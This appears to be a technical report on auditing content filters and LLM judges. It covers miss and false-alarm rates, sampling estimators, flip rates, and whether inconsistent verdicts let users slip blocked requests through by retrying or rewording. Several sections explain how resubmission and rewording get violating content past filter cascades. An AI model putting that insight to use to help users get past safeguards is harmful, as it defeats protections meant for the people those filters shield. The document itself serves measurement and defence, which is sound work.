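# Measuring whether inconsistent content filters help users evade them by trying again

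## Content filters, their errors and what inconsistency means

A content filter is software that checks a message against a policy and then allows or blocks it. Social networks run filters on posts, comments and videos, and companies that offer chatbots run them on users' requests and the model's replies. Large services usually combine several filters, since the cheap ones make crude mistakes and the more accurate ones cost too much to run on everything. The filters' decisions, or verdicts, sometimes conflict. A service may block a request and then allow the same request five minutes later, and a blocked user often has little to lose by trying again. Inconsistent filters may therefore leak more than consistent ones, meaning that they allow more messages that violate the policy. This is hard to show, because a filter can also leak for reasons unrelated to inconsistency.

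### The path of one message

Suppose someone sends a message to a chatbot whose operator runs four checks in turn. The cheapest to run is a keyword rule, which blocks any message containing a listed word or pattern, whatever the writer meant. *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (2026), a study of influencers' posts, used word rules as a first stage because they are cheap, transparent and identical on every platform. It left the final label to a language model because a match does not show how the writer used the phrase. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, note that early keyword systems were too rigid and caught very little of the hate speech in real-world data.

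A classifier, which is a trained model, then scores how likely the message is to break the policy. The filter blocks the message if the score passes a threshold that the operator sets. By default, Microsoft's filter for the models it hosts grades violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm at four levels of severity and blocks content rated medium or above. Google's *Safety settings*, the documentation for filters on its Gemini models, describes blocking content based on the probability that it is unsafe, rather than its severity. A message that could do severe harm may therefore pass if the classifier rates it as probably safe.

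The third check is an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether the message breaks a written policy. It can weigh context that a word list cannot, and it can give reasons. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), the models were asked to quote the policy passages relevant to each decision. An LLM judge may also have a threshold. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the filter compares the probability that the model assigns to "violation" with a chosen value. LLM judges cost more to run but are not always better. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples can still outperform the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which reason directly from a policy.

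If all three allow the message, it reaches the chatbot's own model, which may refuse because of its training. OpenAI lists such refusals as one layer of its defences against cyber abuse, alongside system-level classifiers and offline detection.

Operators seldom run every filter on every message. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a system for platforms that receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day, in which a lightweight model clears the low-risk videos and a model that needs more compute examines only the rest. OpenAI likewise uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its internal reasoning model will assess. In the influencer study, 86% of posts never reached the language model. A message gets through such a cascade as soon as one stage clears it, whereas it would have to pass every filter if all of them checked every message and any of them could block it.

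What the user learns from a block also varies. Google returns an error code that distinguishes a blocklist hit from a block by a safety filter, and its sample error text ends "Please modify your input and retry." Microsoft names the risk category that triggered the filter. These messages go to an application's developers, who choose how much to pass on to users. A refusal by the model itself can be much less clear. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, sorted more than 700,000 chatbot replies and separated outright refusals from "soft" moderation, such as evasive or partial answers. Someone who gets an evasive answer may not realise that anything was withheld, and an auditor has to decide in advance whether such an answer counts as a block.

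### Two kinds of error

A filter can allow a message that breaks the policy or block one that does not. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of violating messages that the filter allows. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of permitted messages that it blocks. Prevalence is the share of traffic that breaks the policy, or the share of views that are of content that breaks it.

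*Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) gives counts that can be used to calculate these. It tested filters that hide recommended content a user does not want, so "violating" here means an item matched the user's own rules. In one test, 39 of the 266 items were violating.

| Filter | Violating, blocked | Violating, allowed | Permitted, blocked | Permitted, allowed | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
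|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 6 | 33 | 26 | 201 | 33/39 = 85% | 26/227 = 11% |
| LLM judge (text only) | 32 | 7 | 109 | 118 | 7/39 = 18% | 109/227 = 48% |

The LLM judge caught far more violations but also blocked nearly half of the permitted messages. Neither rate depends on how common violations are, but the share of blocks that are correct does. In this sample, 15% of messages were violations, and 23% of the judge's blocks were correct. If only 1% were violations and the error rates stayed the same, the judge would block 82 of the 100 violating messages in every 10,000, along with about 4,750 permitted ones. Fewer than 2% of its blocks would then be correct, and most people who retried after a block would have done nothing wrong.

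Moving a threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. For example, a classifier might give four violating messages the scores 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and six permitted ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter misses one violating message and blocks one permitted message. At 0.75 it blocks no permitted messages but misses two violating ones. At 0.25 it misses no violating messages but blocks two permitted ones. No threshold classifies all ten correctly, because the scores of the two groups overlap.

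An operator can ease this trade-off between misses and false alarms by sending messages with mid-range scores to human reviewers. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, built a hate-speech filter that allowed messages scoring below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to human review. They chose the thresholds that needed the least review while allowing at most 5% of hateful messages and flagging at most 10% of the others. On the 738 English messages they used for tuning, the filter allowed 4.8% of hateful messages, flagged 7.3% of the others and sent 13.4% of all messages to reviewers.

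### Four kinds of inconsistency

The word "inconsistent" covers four situations, which need different tests and give a user different openings.

The simplest kind of inconsistency is when a filter gives different verdicts on the same message. A fixed keyword rule cannot do this, but a language model can, because it usually picks its output partly at random. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that even JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities and generates no text, does not always give identical answers to identical input. This kind of inconsistency is measured by the flip rate, the share of messages whose verdict changes when they are resubmitted unchanged.

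A filter may also treat messages of equal meaning differently. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues ran 3,017 messages through their filter in plain English and again in a mixture of Tamil and English, with the thresholds unchanged. The filter took different actions on the two versions of 26.5% of the messages. With the mixed versions, the miss rate fell from 4.0% to 1.1%, while the share of messages sent to review rose from 13.8% to 29.7% and the false alarm rate from 6.9% to 10.4%. So a filter can be very inconsistent without letting more violating content through, if the variation mostly makes it more cautious. But these are net figures, so the filter may still have caught some hateful messages in English and missed them in the mixture, and a persistent user would find those messages.

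Two filters may disagree about the same message. In the table above, the keyword rule blocked 32 items and the LLM judge 141, so they must have given different verdicts on at least 109 of the 266. Li and colleagues sent the same 100 benign requests to several judges under one policy. JEV flagged 27% and the LLM judges between 9% and 17%, so JEV must have disagreed with each of them on some requests. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. This gap is weaker evidence of disagreement, because the systems do not share a scale and a lower score can still be above an operator's threshold. A message that filters disagree about gets through if they are arranged in a cascade, but is stopped if any one of them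 can block it.

Finally, verdicts can change between software versions or between parts of a product. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes a model's starting point. The classifiers were about equally accurate overall, but the verdict on roughly 30% of the samples could change with the seed. Human annotators had agreed unanimously on some of those samples, so the conflicts were not confined to borderline cases. A user normally faces only one of these models at a time, and can exploit the difference only when the operator replaces a model or runs two side by side.

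Users can take advantage of differences between parts of a product at any time. Lipphardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek's model gave soft refusals at a rate 15.2% higher, in relative terms, when they ran it on their own machines than when they used the company's online service. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, queries about German politics were moderated about 74% more often when sent from India than from Brazil. Microsoft warns developers that an application's design and settings can affect what its filters do, so two products built on the same model may behave differently. Tests for these differences also pick up random variation in the model, so researchers have to repeat each query to tell the two apart.

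### Why errors and inconsistency are different things

Two filters can have the same miss rate on first attempts but differ in whether resending blocked messages helps users evade them. For example, two filters might each miss 20 of 100 violating messages. If the first always allows the same 20, users can't get any of the other 80 through by resending them. The second allows any violating message with a probability of 20% on each attempt, so resending the 80 it blocked would get about 16 through.

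Real filters make many repeatable errors. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four LLM judges with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. The judges tended to over-react to offensive wording and under-react to harmful intent. On one set of public comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 9% of those that broke a rule about wording and 75% of those that broke a rule about intent. The reference labels came from a formula applied to another model's scores, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap that wide is a bias in one direction, and sending the comment again would do little to remove it.

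A perfectly consistent filter can still be evaded. If it always misses some category of content, that content gets through on the first attempt. If it returns the same verdict for identical messages but not for messages of equal meaning, a user can reword a message until the filter allows it. Stable verdicts may even help the user, because each one gives reliable information about where the filter draws the line, while a random filter's verdicts are noisy. A log that shows three failed attempts and then a success fits a random filter and a consistent one equally well.

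### The claims to test

The hypothesis that inconsistency helps users evade filters is a chain of five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. **Verdicts vary.** Auditors can resubmit identical messages, submit pairs of equal meaning, and run one sample through every filter, version and access route.
2. **Users notice.** This needs surveys, or a difference in behaviour between users who have met conflicting verdicts and similar users who have not.
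3. **They try again.** Logs have to link a user's messages after a block. They also need a comparison with messages that met no block, since people often reword and repeat themselves anyway.
4. **Later tries succeed more often than chance allows.** Chance here is the success rate of a blind retry, a resubmission that makes no use of what earlier verdicts revealed. The evidence is a higher rate for adaptive retries, which users change in response to those verdicts.
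5. **Violating content gets through that a consistent system would have stopped.** This needs a comparison with a system that has the same miss rate on first attempts and less variation, and an independent judgement that the content really was violating. A retry that gets a harmless message past a false alarm is a success for the user and no evasion at all.

The fifth claim can hold even where the second and fourth fail. When an error message tells people to modify their input and retry, they may do so without having noticed any inconsistency. And if verdicts are random enough, users who learn nothing will still leak content by pressing send again.

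How much a single filter failure matters depends on the harm. A threatening post does its damage as soon as it is published. Someone seeking biological or chemical weapons, however, would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, according to OpenAI's safety documentation for its GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI expects such people to rely on "persistent probing", and worries less about one reply that gets past one layer of safeguards. To measure that threat, an auditor has to count how often a user succeeds across a whole project instead of stopping the test at the first success.

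## Estimating how often a filter misses or wrongly blocks

Before comparing filters with equal miss rates, an auditor has to measure those rates. That was easy for the 266 items tabulated earlier because every item had a label. On a live service, people label at most a tiny share of the traffic, so the auditor has to estimate from samples how often the filter misses and how often it wrongly blocks.

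### What blocked messages can reveal

Suppose a filter allows 1,000,000 messages in a week and blocks 10,000. Reviewers label a random sample of the blocked messages and find that 80% broke the policy. This share, the filter's precision, implies that the filter caught about 8,000 violations and wrongly blocked about 2,000 messages. Precision doesn't measure the miss rate, because every missed violation is among the messages the filter allowed. The filter missed 1% of violations if 81 of the allowed messages broke the policy, and half if 8,000 did.

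The false alarm rate is easier to estimate. When violations are rare, almost every message the filter lets through is permitted, so the 2,000 wrongful blocks are about 0.2% of permitted messages, almost regardless of how many violations the filter misses.

Published counts of blocks and appeals also aren't enough to calculate a filter's precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, because people differ in how readily they appeal. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy describes how Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The jump could have meant more violations, better detection or more wrongful blocks. Appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, so wrongful blocks had probably increased.

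Such records can still give minimum error rates. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, give the example of a platform that removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. At least 4.7% of its removals were wrong, however few users appealed. If the platform also removes 140,000 items that it had left up until users reported them, it missed at least 140,000 violations and caught at most a million, so its miss rate was at least 12%. These figures hold only if the 47,000 excludes reversals made out of goodwill and the million includes violating content removed by any route. They also don't show how high the error rates could be. A platform with few successful appeals may make few mistakes, or it may simply grant few appeals.

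### Sampling rare violations

To estimate the miss rate, the auditor has to look for violations among allowed messages, where they are usually scarce. If 0.1% of messages break the policy, a random sample of 3,000 contains three violations on average, and about one sample in twenty contains none. The typical relative error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of violations found, which is 58% for three violations. To reduce this to 10%, the auditor would need to find 100 violations, which would require labeling about 100,000 messages.

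Auditors can make better use of their labels by sampling allowed and blocked messages separately, which lets them choose how many of each to label. In the example above, only 1% of messages were blocked, so a single random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 blocked ones, too few to estimate precision well.

Within the allowed group, the auditor can then oversample the messages that a classifier scores as most likely to be violating. To correct for this, the auditor weights each message by the inverse of its probability of selection, so a message drawn with a probability of 1 in 25 counts as 25 messages. The table shows how this might work for the million allowed messages.

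| Allowed messages | Number | Labelled | Weight | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 50,000 | 2,000 | 25 | 42 | 1,050 |
| Low score | 950,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 1 | 950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | | 43 | 2,000 |

Without the weights, 43 violations in 3,000 labels would suggest that 1.4% of allowed messages were violating. The weighted estimate is 0.2%.

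Almost half of that estimate rests on a single low-scoring message, so oversampling has not helped here. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is about 960 violations, compared with about 820 for a plain random sample of 3,000. Oversampling failed because the score put nearly half the violations in the low group. If it had put 1,900 of the 2,000 violations in the high group, the same 3,000 labels would have given a standard error of about 375. The score should come from a different model than the filter under test, because a violation that the filter confidently missed would get a low score from that filter and land in the group the auditor samples at the lowest rate.

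### Pinterest's daily measurements

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It measures prevalence by views, so an item with 10,000 views counts 10,000 times as much as an item with one. The population is everything users saw that day, which excludes content that a filter blocked before anyone saw it. The system can therefore measure violating content that a filter missed, but not content that it wrongly blocked. An auditor could use the same method for a chatbot, counting each message once because it has one recipient.

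The system draws each item with a probability proportional to a weight:

weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The score comes from Pinterest's safety models, and an item without a score gets a stand-in value such as the day's median. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect an item's chance of selection. Pinterest sets both to 1, so an item with twice the views or twice the score is about twice as likely to be selected. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection, because weighting can't account for items that could never be selected.

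To undo this favouritism, the system uses the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator. It divides each sampled item's views by the probability of drawing that item, adds up the results for the violating items, and divides by the same sum for all sampled items:

estimated prevalence = Σ(views × label ÷ probability) ÷ Σ(views ÷ probability)

The label is 1 for a violating item and 0 for any other. With both exponents at 1 and a negligible ε, the views cancel out and each item's weight is 1 divided by its score. If five sampled items have scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, their weights are 2, 2, 10, 20 and 50, which add up to 84. If only the first item is violating, the estimated prevalence is 2/84, or 2.4%, although a fifth of the sample is violating.

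In this small sample, the last item carries more than half the total weight. The effective sample size, which accounts for this unevenness, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 84² ÷ 3,008, or about 2.3, so the five labels are about as informative as 2.3 labels from an evenly weighted sample.

Dobi and colleagues tested different degrees of oversampling, set by γ, on a simulated population of 300,000 items, with 10,000 labels per sample. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. At γ = 2, the interval narrowed by roughly another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the number of labels. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample was violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated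 each estimate. On Pinterest, sampling by score as well as views found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels, depending on the policy.

Scores become less accurate as content changes, but the estimate does not depend on their accuracy. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the scores in the simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, while the interval widened by 27% and then by 63%. The effective sample size hardly changed, so an auditor also has to track the number of violations found.

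At Pinterest, a language model labels the sampled items, following a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. Before using a new metric, Pinterest compares the model's labels with experts' labels and with the majority vote of three human reviewers. Once the metric is in use, people review a random part of each day's sample to catch any change in the model's behaviour. This approach costs less than a tenth as much as human review alone.

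The experts are needed because ordinary reviewers also make mistakes. Across two policies, the majority vote of three reviewers scored about three percentage points higher than a single reviewer on F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of violations caught). Language models varied more, with recall on one policy ranging from 14 points below the single reviewer's to 4 points above it, depending on the model and its settings.

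Pinterest also keeps its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if a filter and the people checking it misapply the policy in the same way, the filter's measured precision will be too high. Such shared errors would also hide misses. An auditor who tests an LLM judge should not use the same model and prompt to decide which messages were violating.

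### When the labeller makes mistakes

Labellers also miss some violations and wrongly flag other content. When violations are rare, even a tiny false alarm rate can greatly inflate the count. Suppose 1,000 of a million views are of violating content, a prevalence of 0.1%. A labeller with a false alarm rate of 0.1% wrongly flags 999 of the other 999,000 views. Even if it catches all 1,000 violations, about half of its flags are wrong. If its recall is 90%, it catches 900 violations and flags 1,899 views in total, which overstates the number of violations by 90%.

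In general, the two kinds of error combine like this:

measured prevalence = recall × true prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − true prevalence)

Low recall reduces a prevalence estimate only by the share of violations missed, so a labeller that catches half of all violations and raises no false alarms gives an estimate of half the true prevalence. False alarms can inflate the estimate, relative to the true figure, without limit as violations become rarer. At a true prevalence of 0.01%, a labeller with perfect recall and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would give an estimate eleven times too high. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to keep false alarms as low as possible while holding recall above a set level.

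If the auditor knows both of the labeller's rates, the equation can be solved for the true prevalence. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

The correction for labelling errors subtracts the false alarm rate from the measured prevalence, then divides the result by recall minus the false alarm rate. For a measured prevalence of 0.5%, a false alarm rate of 0.2% and a recall of 90%, the corrected prevalence is 0.3 ÷ 89.8, or about 0.33%. This is about a third lower than the measured prevalence, and the difference is due to labelling errors.

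The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on both rates, and the false alarm rate is harder to measure. Suppose the 0.5% comes from 10,000 randomly sampled messages, the false alarm rate from 1,000 messages that experts judged permitted, and the recall from 200 that they judged violating. Dobi and colleagues' formula then gives the corrected prevalence a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points, more than half the estimate. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate, so experts would need to check thousands more permitted messages, and checking more violations would hardly help. Pinterest reports the uncorrected prevalence unless the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of that prevalence or the model's labels drift too far from human ones.

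Corrections can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to look for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 UK police incident logs. The model labelled 12.8% of them as showing evidence of substance misuse. A related correction, based on human review of the model's labels, reduced this estimate to 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

The correction does not always give a usable estimate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of comments from different peer reviewers were similar. On a test set it wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false alarm rate of 3.2%. The formula gives a negative result for any measured rate below 3.2%, so the study set such results to zero. These zeros mean only that false alarms could account for everything the model flagged. Missed failures were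 the problem in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where an LLM judge caught about a fifth of the known types of failure in an automated transaction service. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, and no formula can estimate the prevalence of failures from that result.

The correction also assumes that the labeller's error rates are the same for every message. They probably differ between allowed and blocked messages, because the violations a filter allows tend to look harmless, and a labeller may miss them for the same reason. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates an LLM judge's error rates from a separate calibration set with known labels. An auditor needs two such sets, one from the filter's allowed messages and one from its blocked messages, drawn with the same selection probabilities as the main samples.

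### Calculating the miss rate

Suppose the auditor in the example draws a simple random sample of 3,000 from the million allowed messages, and experts find six violations. That is 0.2% of the sample, which implies about 2,000 missed violations in the full million. The sample of blocked messages implied that about 8,000 of the 10,000 were violations. The estimated miss rate is therefore 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 8,000), or 20%.

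The estimate of missed violations is imprecise because it relies on only six violations found in the allowed sample. A 95% confidence interval for that count runs from about 2.2 to 13.1, which corresponds to between 730 and 4,350 missed violations and a miss rate of roughly 8% to 35%. This range treats the precision as known, but allowing for error in it makes little difference. If the precision came from 500 blocked messages, its interval would be 76.5% to 83.5%, which moves the miss rate only between 19% and 21%. Additional labels are therefore more useful on allowed messages. Labelling 30,000 of them and finding 60 violations would narrow the miss rate interval to between 16% and 24%.

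Label errors would matter far more. Suppose a language model with a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90% had found the six violations. About three of the six would then be false alarms, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would lower the estimate to about 1,110 missed violations and a miss rate of 12%. It makes sense to have experts check all six candidates, since there are so few.

The 20% rate is per message and mixes first attempts with retries. A user who sends the same request until it gets through adds several catches and one miss to the count. To find the miss rate on first attempts, the auditor has to sample whole retry chains.

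### When the sample contains no violations

An auditor may label thousands of allowed messages and find no violations. By the rule of three, if a random sample of n allowed messages contains no violations, the 95% upper limit on the share of allowed messages that are violations is about 3/n. This holds because, if that share is p, the probability of finding no violations in n draws is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3.

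With no violations in 3,000 allowed messages, the share of allowed messages that are violations could be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 in the million. Since the filter caught 8,000, its miss rate could be as high as 11%. To show a miss rate below 1%, the auditor would have to label about 37,000 allowed messages without finding a violation. The rule applies to random samples and assumes that the labeller would recognise any violation.

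### What official rules require

In the European Union, Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires online services, apart from most small ones, to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) supplies the reporting template, which has applied since July 2025. The template calls for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", separately for each moderation system. If this wording is taken literally, recall cannot be calculated, because removed content includes nothing the system missed. The instructions for these figures do not set a sample size or call for a confidence interval.

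Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure when violations are rare, as Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) pointed out. The filter in the worked example made 4,000 errors in 1,010,000 verdicts, so it was 99.6% accurate even though it missed a fifth of violations. If it had blocked nothing, it would still have been 99% accurate.

The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the figures of eight large platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The table below shows some of these figures, and its last column is one minus the reported recall.

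| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 48% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 5% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 1.4% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 99.85% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 0.04% |

These numbers cannot be used to rank the platforms. YouTube's three figures for user content are consistent only if about 1.1% of the items measured were violating, and a system that blocked nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate on those items. YouTube may have counted violations as misses when other systems or people removed them. Snapchat's figures cannot all describe the same set of verdicts. For every 100 violations it caught, a precision of 94% implies about six wrongful blocks, and a recall of 95% implies about five misses. Even if the set included no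 correctly allowed items, the accuracy would be 100/111, or 90%, but Snapchat reported 84%.

Agarwal and colleagues note that the Act leaves "accuracy" undefined. A platform may estimate it by reviewing a sample of its decisions again, or calculate it as the share of decisions that users' complaints did not overturn. A platform that uses the second method can improve its figure by granting fewer complaints. The template requires platforms to give details of each indicator, so a reader can look for the method before using the number.

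China's rules are more specific about samples. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, sets safety requirements for public generative AI services and took effect in November 2025. In its reference method, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of 31 listed types of risk. Testers also draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. For training data, people check at least 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass.

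A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to separate a clearly good model from a clearly bad one. A model that answers 8% of such questions unsafely will almost always pass, and one that answers 12% unsafely will fail about 97% of the time. A model at exactly 10% has a roughly even chance of passing. The refusal test is less precise, since a model that wrongly answers 7% of forbidden questions will still pass about one time in ten. Neither sample gives a precise failure rate for a single type of risk. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a type with the permitted minimum of 20 would contribute about ten to the sample. Even if the model handled all ten safely, its failure rate on that type could be as high as 26%.

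These pass rates cannot give a miss rate for live traffic, even with larger samples. The question bank consists of prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, in proportions that the testers choose, and no weighting can relate them to what users send. The 90% requirement also applies to the model's raw output, before filtering.

The method also does not require asking any question twice, so it cannot separate repeatable failures from random ones. The standard separately requires providers to suspend service to users who repeatedly enter prohibited content.

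## Measuring disagreement within a filter and between filters

Sending the same message to one filter repeatedly measures how much its verdicts vary by chance, and sending it to several filters measures how much they disagree. Neither test needs labels, so an auditor can run both on far more messages than people could review. But without labels, the tests can't show which verdicts are right.

### Resubmitting identical messages

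The auditor draws a sample of messages, fixes the filter's version, settings and policy text, and sends each message twice, unchanged. If 10 of 200 messages get two different verdicts, the flip rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 9%.

Submitting each message more times gives a better estimate of how consistently the filter judges it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) compares every pair of runs. If a filter blocks a message in seven runs out of ten, 21 of the 45 possible pairs conflict, so that message has a flip rate of 47%. The filter's flip rate is the average over all messages. By contrast, the share of messages whose verdict ever changes grows with the number of runs, so it is comparable only between filters that the auditor ran equally often. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and a published uncertainty interval. The auditor should calculate the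 interval by resampling whole messages, because ten verdicts on one message provide little information about the others.

Two technical faults can distort the result. A service that stores its answers may return the first verdict again, which hides flips. An LLM judge may also give an answer with no readable verdict, and an auditor who counts such answers as "allow" will record flips that never happened. In a pilot by Ayyagari, about 24% of one judge's answers had no readable verdict. Ayyagari then required the judges to answer in a fixed format.

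Setting a language model's temperature to zero reduces flips but does not eliminate them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari ran four newer judges ten times each at temperature zero and found flip rates from 0.13%, for Claude Haiku 4.5, to 9.7%. These judges were choosing the better of two answers, so their rates may not carry over to moderation. The remaining flips probably come from the servers. For example, rounding errors can depend on which other requests a server is processing at the same moment. Ayyagari did not test these explanations.

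Flips also tend to be concentrated in a few items. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9%, but on the items where its verdict ever changed, about 40% of pairs of runs conflicted. Roughly 12% of the items therefore produced all the flips. Filters with the same flip rate can respond very differently to retries. A filter has a flip rate of 5% if it decides a tenth of messages as if by coin toss and is completely consistent on the rest, but also if every message has a 2.6% chance of getting its less common verdict. Resending would often work for a few messages in the first case and rarely work for any message in the second. Ten submissions per message are usually enough to distinguish these cases, but two are not.

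### Flip rates in moderation

Li and colleagues measured flips in moderation decisions. They gave the same 100 harmful and 100 benign requests to five LLM judges and JEV, the commercial judge that returns only probabilities. Each judge answered the same five questions, four about kinds of harm and one about severity. They converted the answers into an action using one set of thresholds: pass, review, block or refer to a support service. They then sent all 200 requests twice more and counted how often the action differed from the first.

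| Judge | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Flip rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 21% | 27% | 1.0% (0.3–2.0%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21% | 15% | 7.5% (5.0–10.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 17% | 5.5% (3.5–7.7%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 12% | 12% | 5.8% (3.5–8.3%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 19% | 9% | 4.8% (2.8–7.0%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 11% | 12% | 8.6% (6.1–11.4%) |

A miss is a harmful request that the judge passed, and a false alarm is a benign request that it did not pass. JEV, the most stable judge, almost never changed its action, but it passed a fifth of the harmful requests and had the most false alarms. GLM-5.1 had the lowest miss rate and the highest flip rate. Flip rates also depended on the task. On phishing emails, JEV's action never changed and the LLM judges' flip rates were between 1.5% and 5.2%.

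These flip rates probably overstate how often resubmitting a blocked request would get it through, because a change from "block" to "review" also counts as a flip. The intervals are probably too narrow. They are about as wide as 400 independent comparisons would give, but the comparisons were not independent, because each request was used in two comparisons with the same first verdict.

Thresholds hide much of the variation in a judge's scores. JEV's severity score changed on 75% of resubmissions, but the action changed on only 1.0%, because few of these changes crossed a threshold. An operator could raise the flip rate without changing the model by moving the threshold close to where many scores fall.

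### Separating the effect of a rewrite from chance

An auditor testing whether a filter treats messages with the same meaning alike has to allow for verdicts that change when the same message is resubmitted. If verdicts differ on 12% of messages after rewriting and on 5% after resubmitting them unchanged, rewriting accounts for only about seven of the 12 percentage points.

This subtraction works when both figures come from the same messages. It can greatly overstate the effect of rewriting if the auditor rewrites only messages that the filter has blocked. Suppose that out of 1,000 messages, a filter always allows 800, always blocks 100 and decides the other 100 at random with even odds. Its flip rate is 5%. On the first attempt it blocks about 150 messages, about 50 of them by chance. Resending those 150 unchanged would get about 25 through, or 17%. If rewritten versions got 45 through,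 or 30%, an auditor who subtracted the flip rate would conclude that rewriting added 25 percentage points, when it added about 13.

The remedy is to resend each blocked message both unchanged and rewritten, and to count only changes from "block" to "allow". Even then, 150 messages would give an imprecise estimate. If the rates of 17% and 30% came from two separate samples of that size, the 95% interval for the 13-point difference would be roughly 4 to 23 points. The flip rates in the table above are not a suitable baseline for this test because they include requests that the judges allowed as well as those they blocked.

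### Agreement, kappa and joint misses

The simplest measure for two filters is raw agreement, the share of messages on which they give the same verdict. Suppose that, out of 10,000 messages, both filters flag the same 100, and each flags another 100 that the other allows.

| | Filter B flags | Filter B allows |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A flags | 100 | 100 |
| Filter A allows | 100 | 9,700 |

The filters agree on 9,800 messages, or 98%. That sounds impressive, but they would agree on most messages even if they flagged at random, because each allows 98% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

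kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the probability that both would flag a message, plus the probability that both would allow it, if their verdicts were unrelated. Here that is 0.02² + 0.98², or 0.9608. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By convention, researchers call values between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate".

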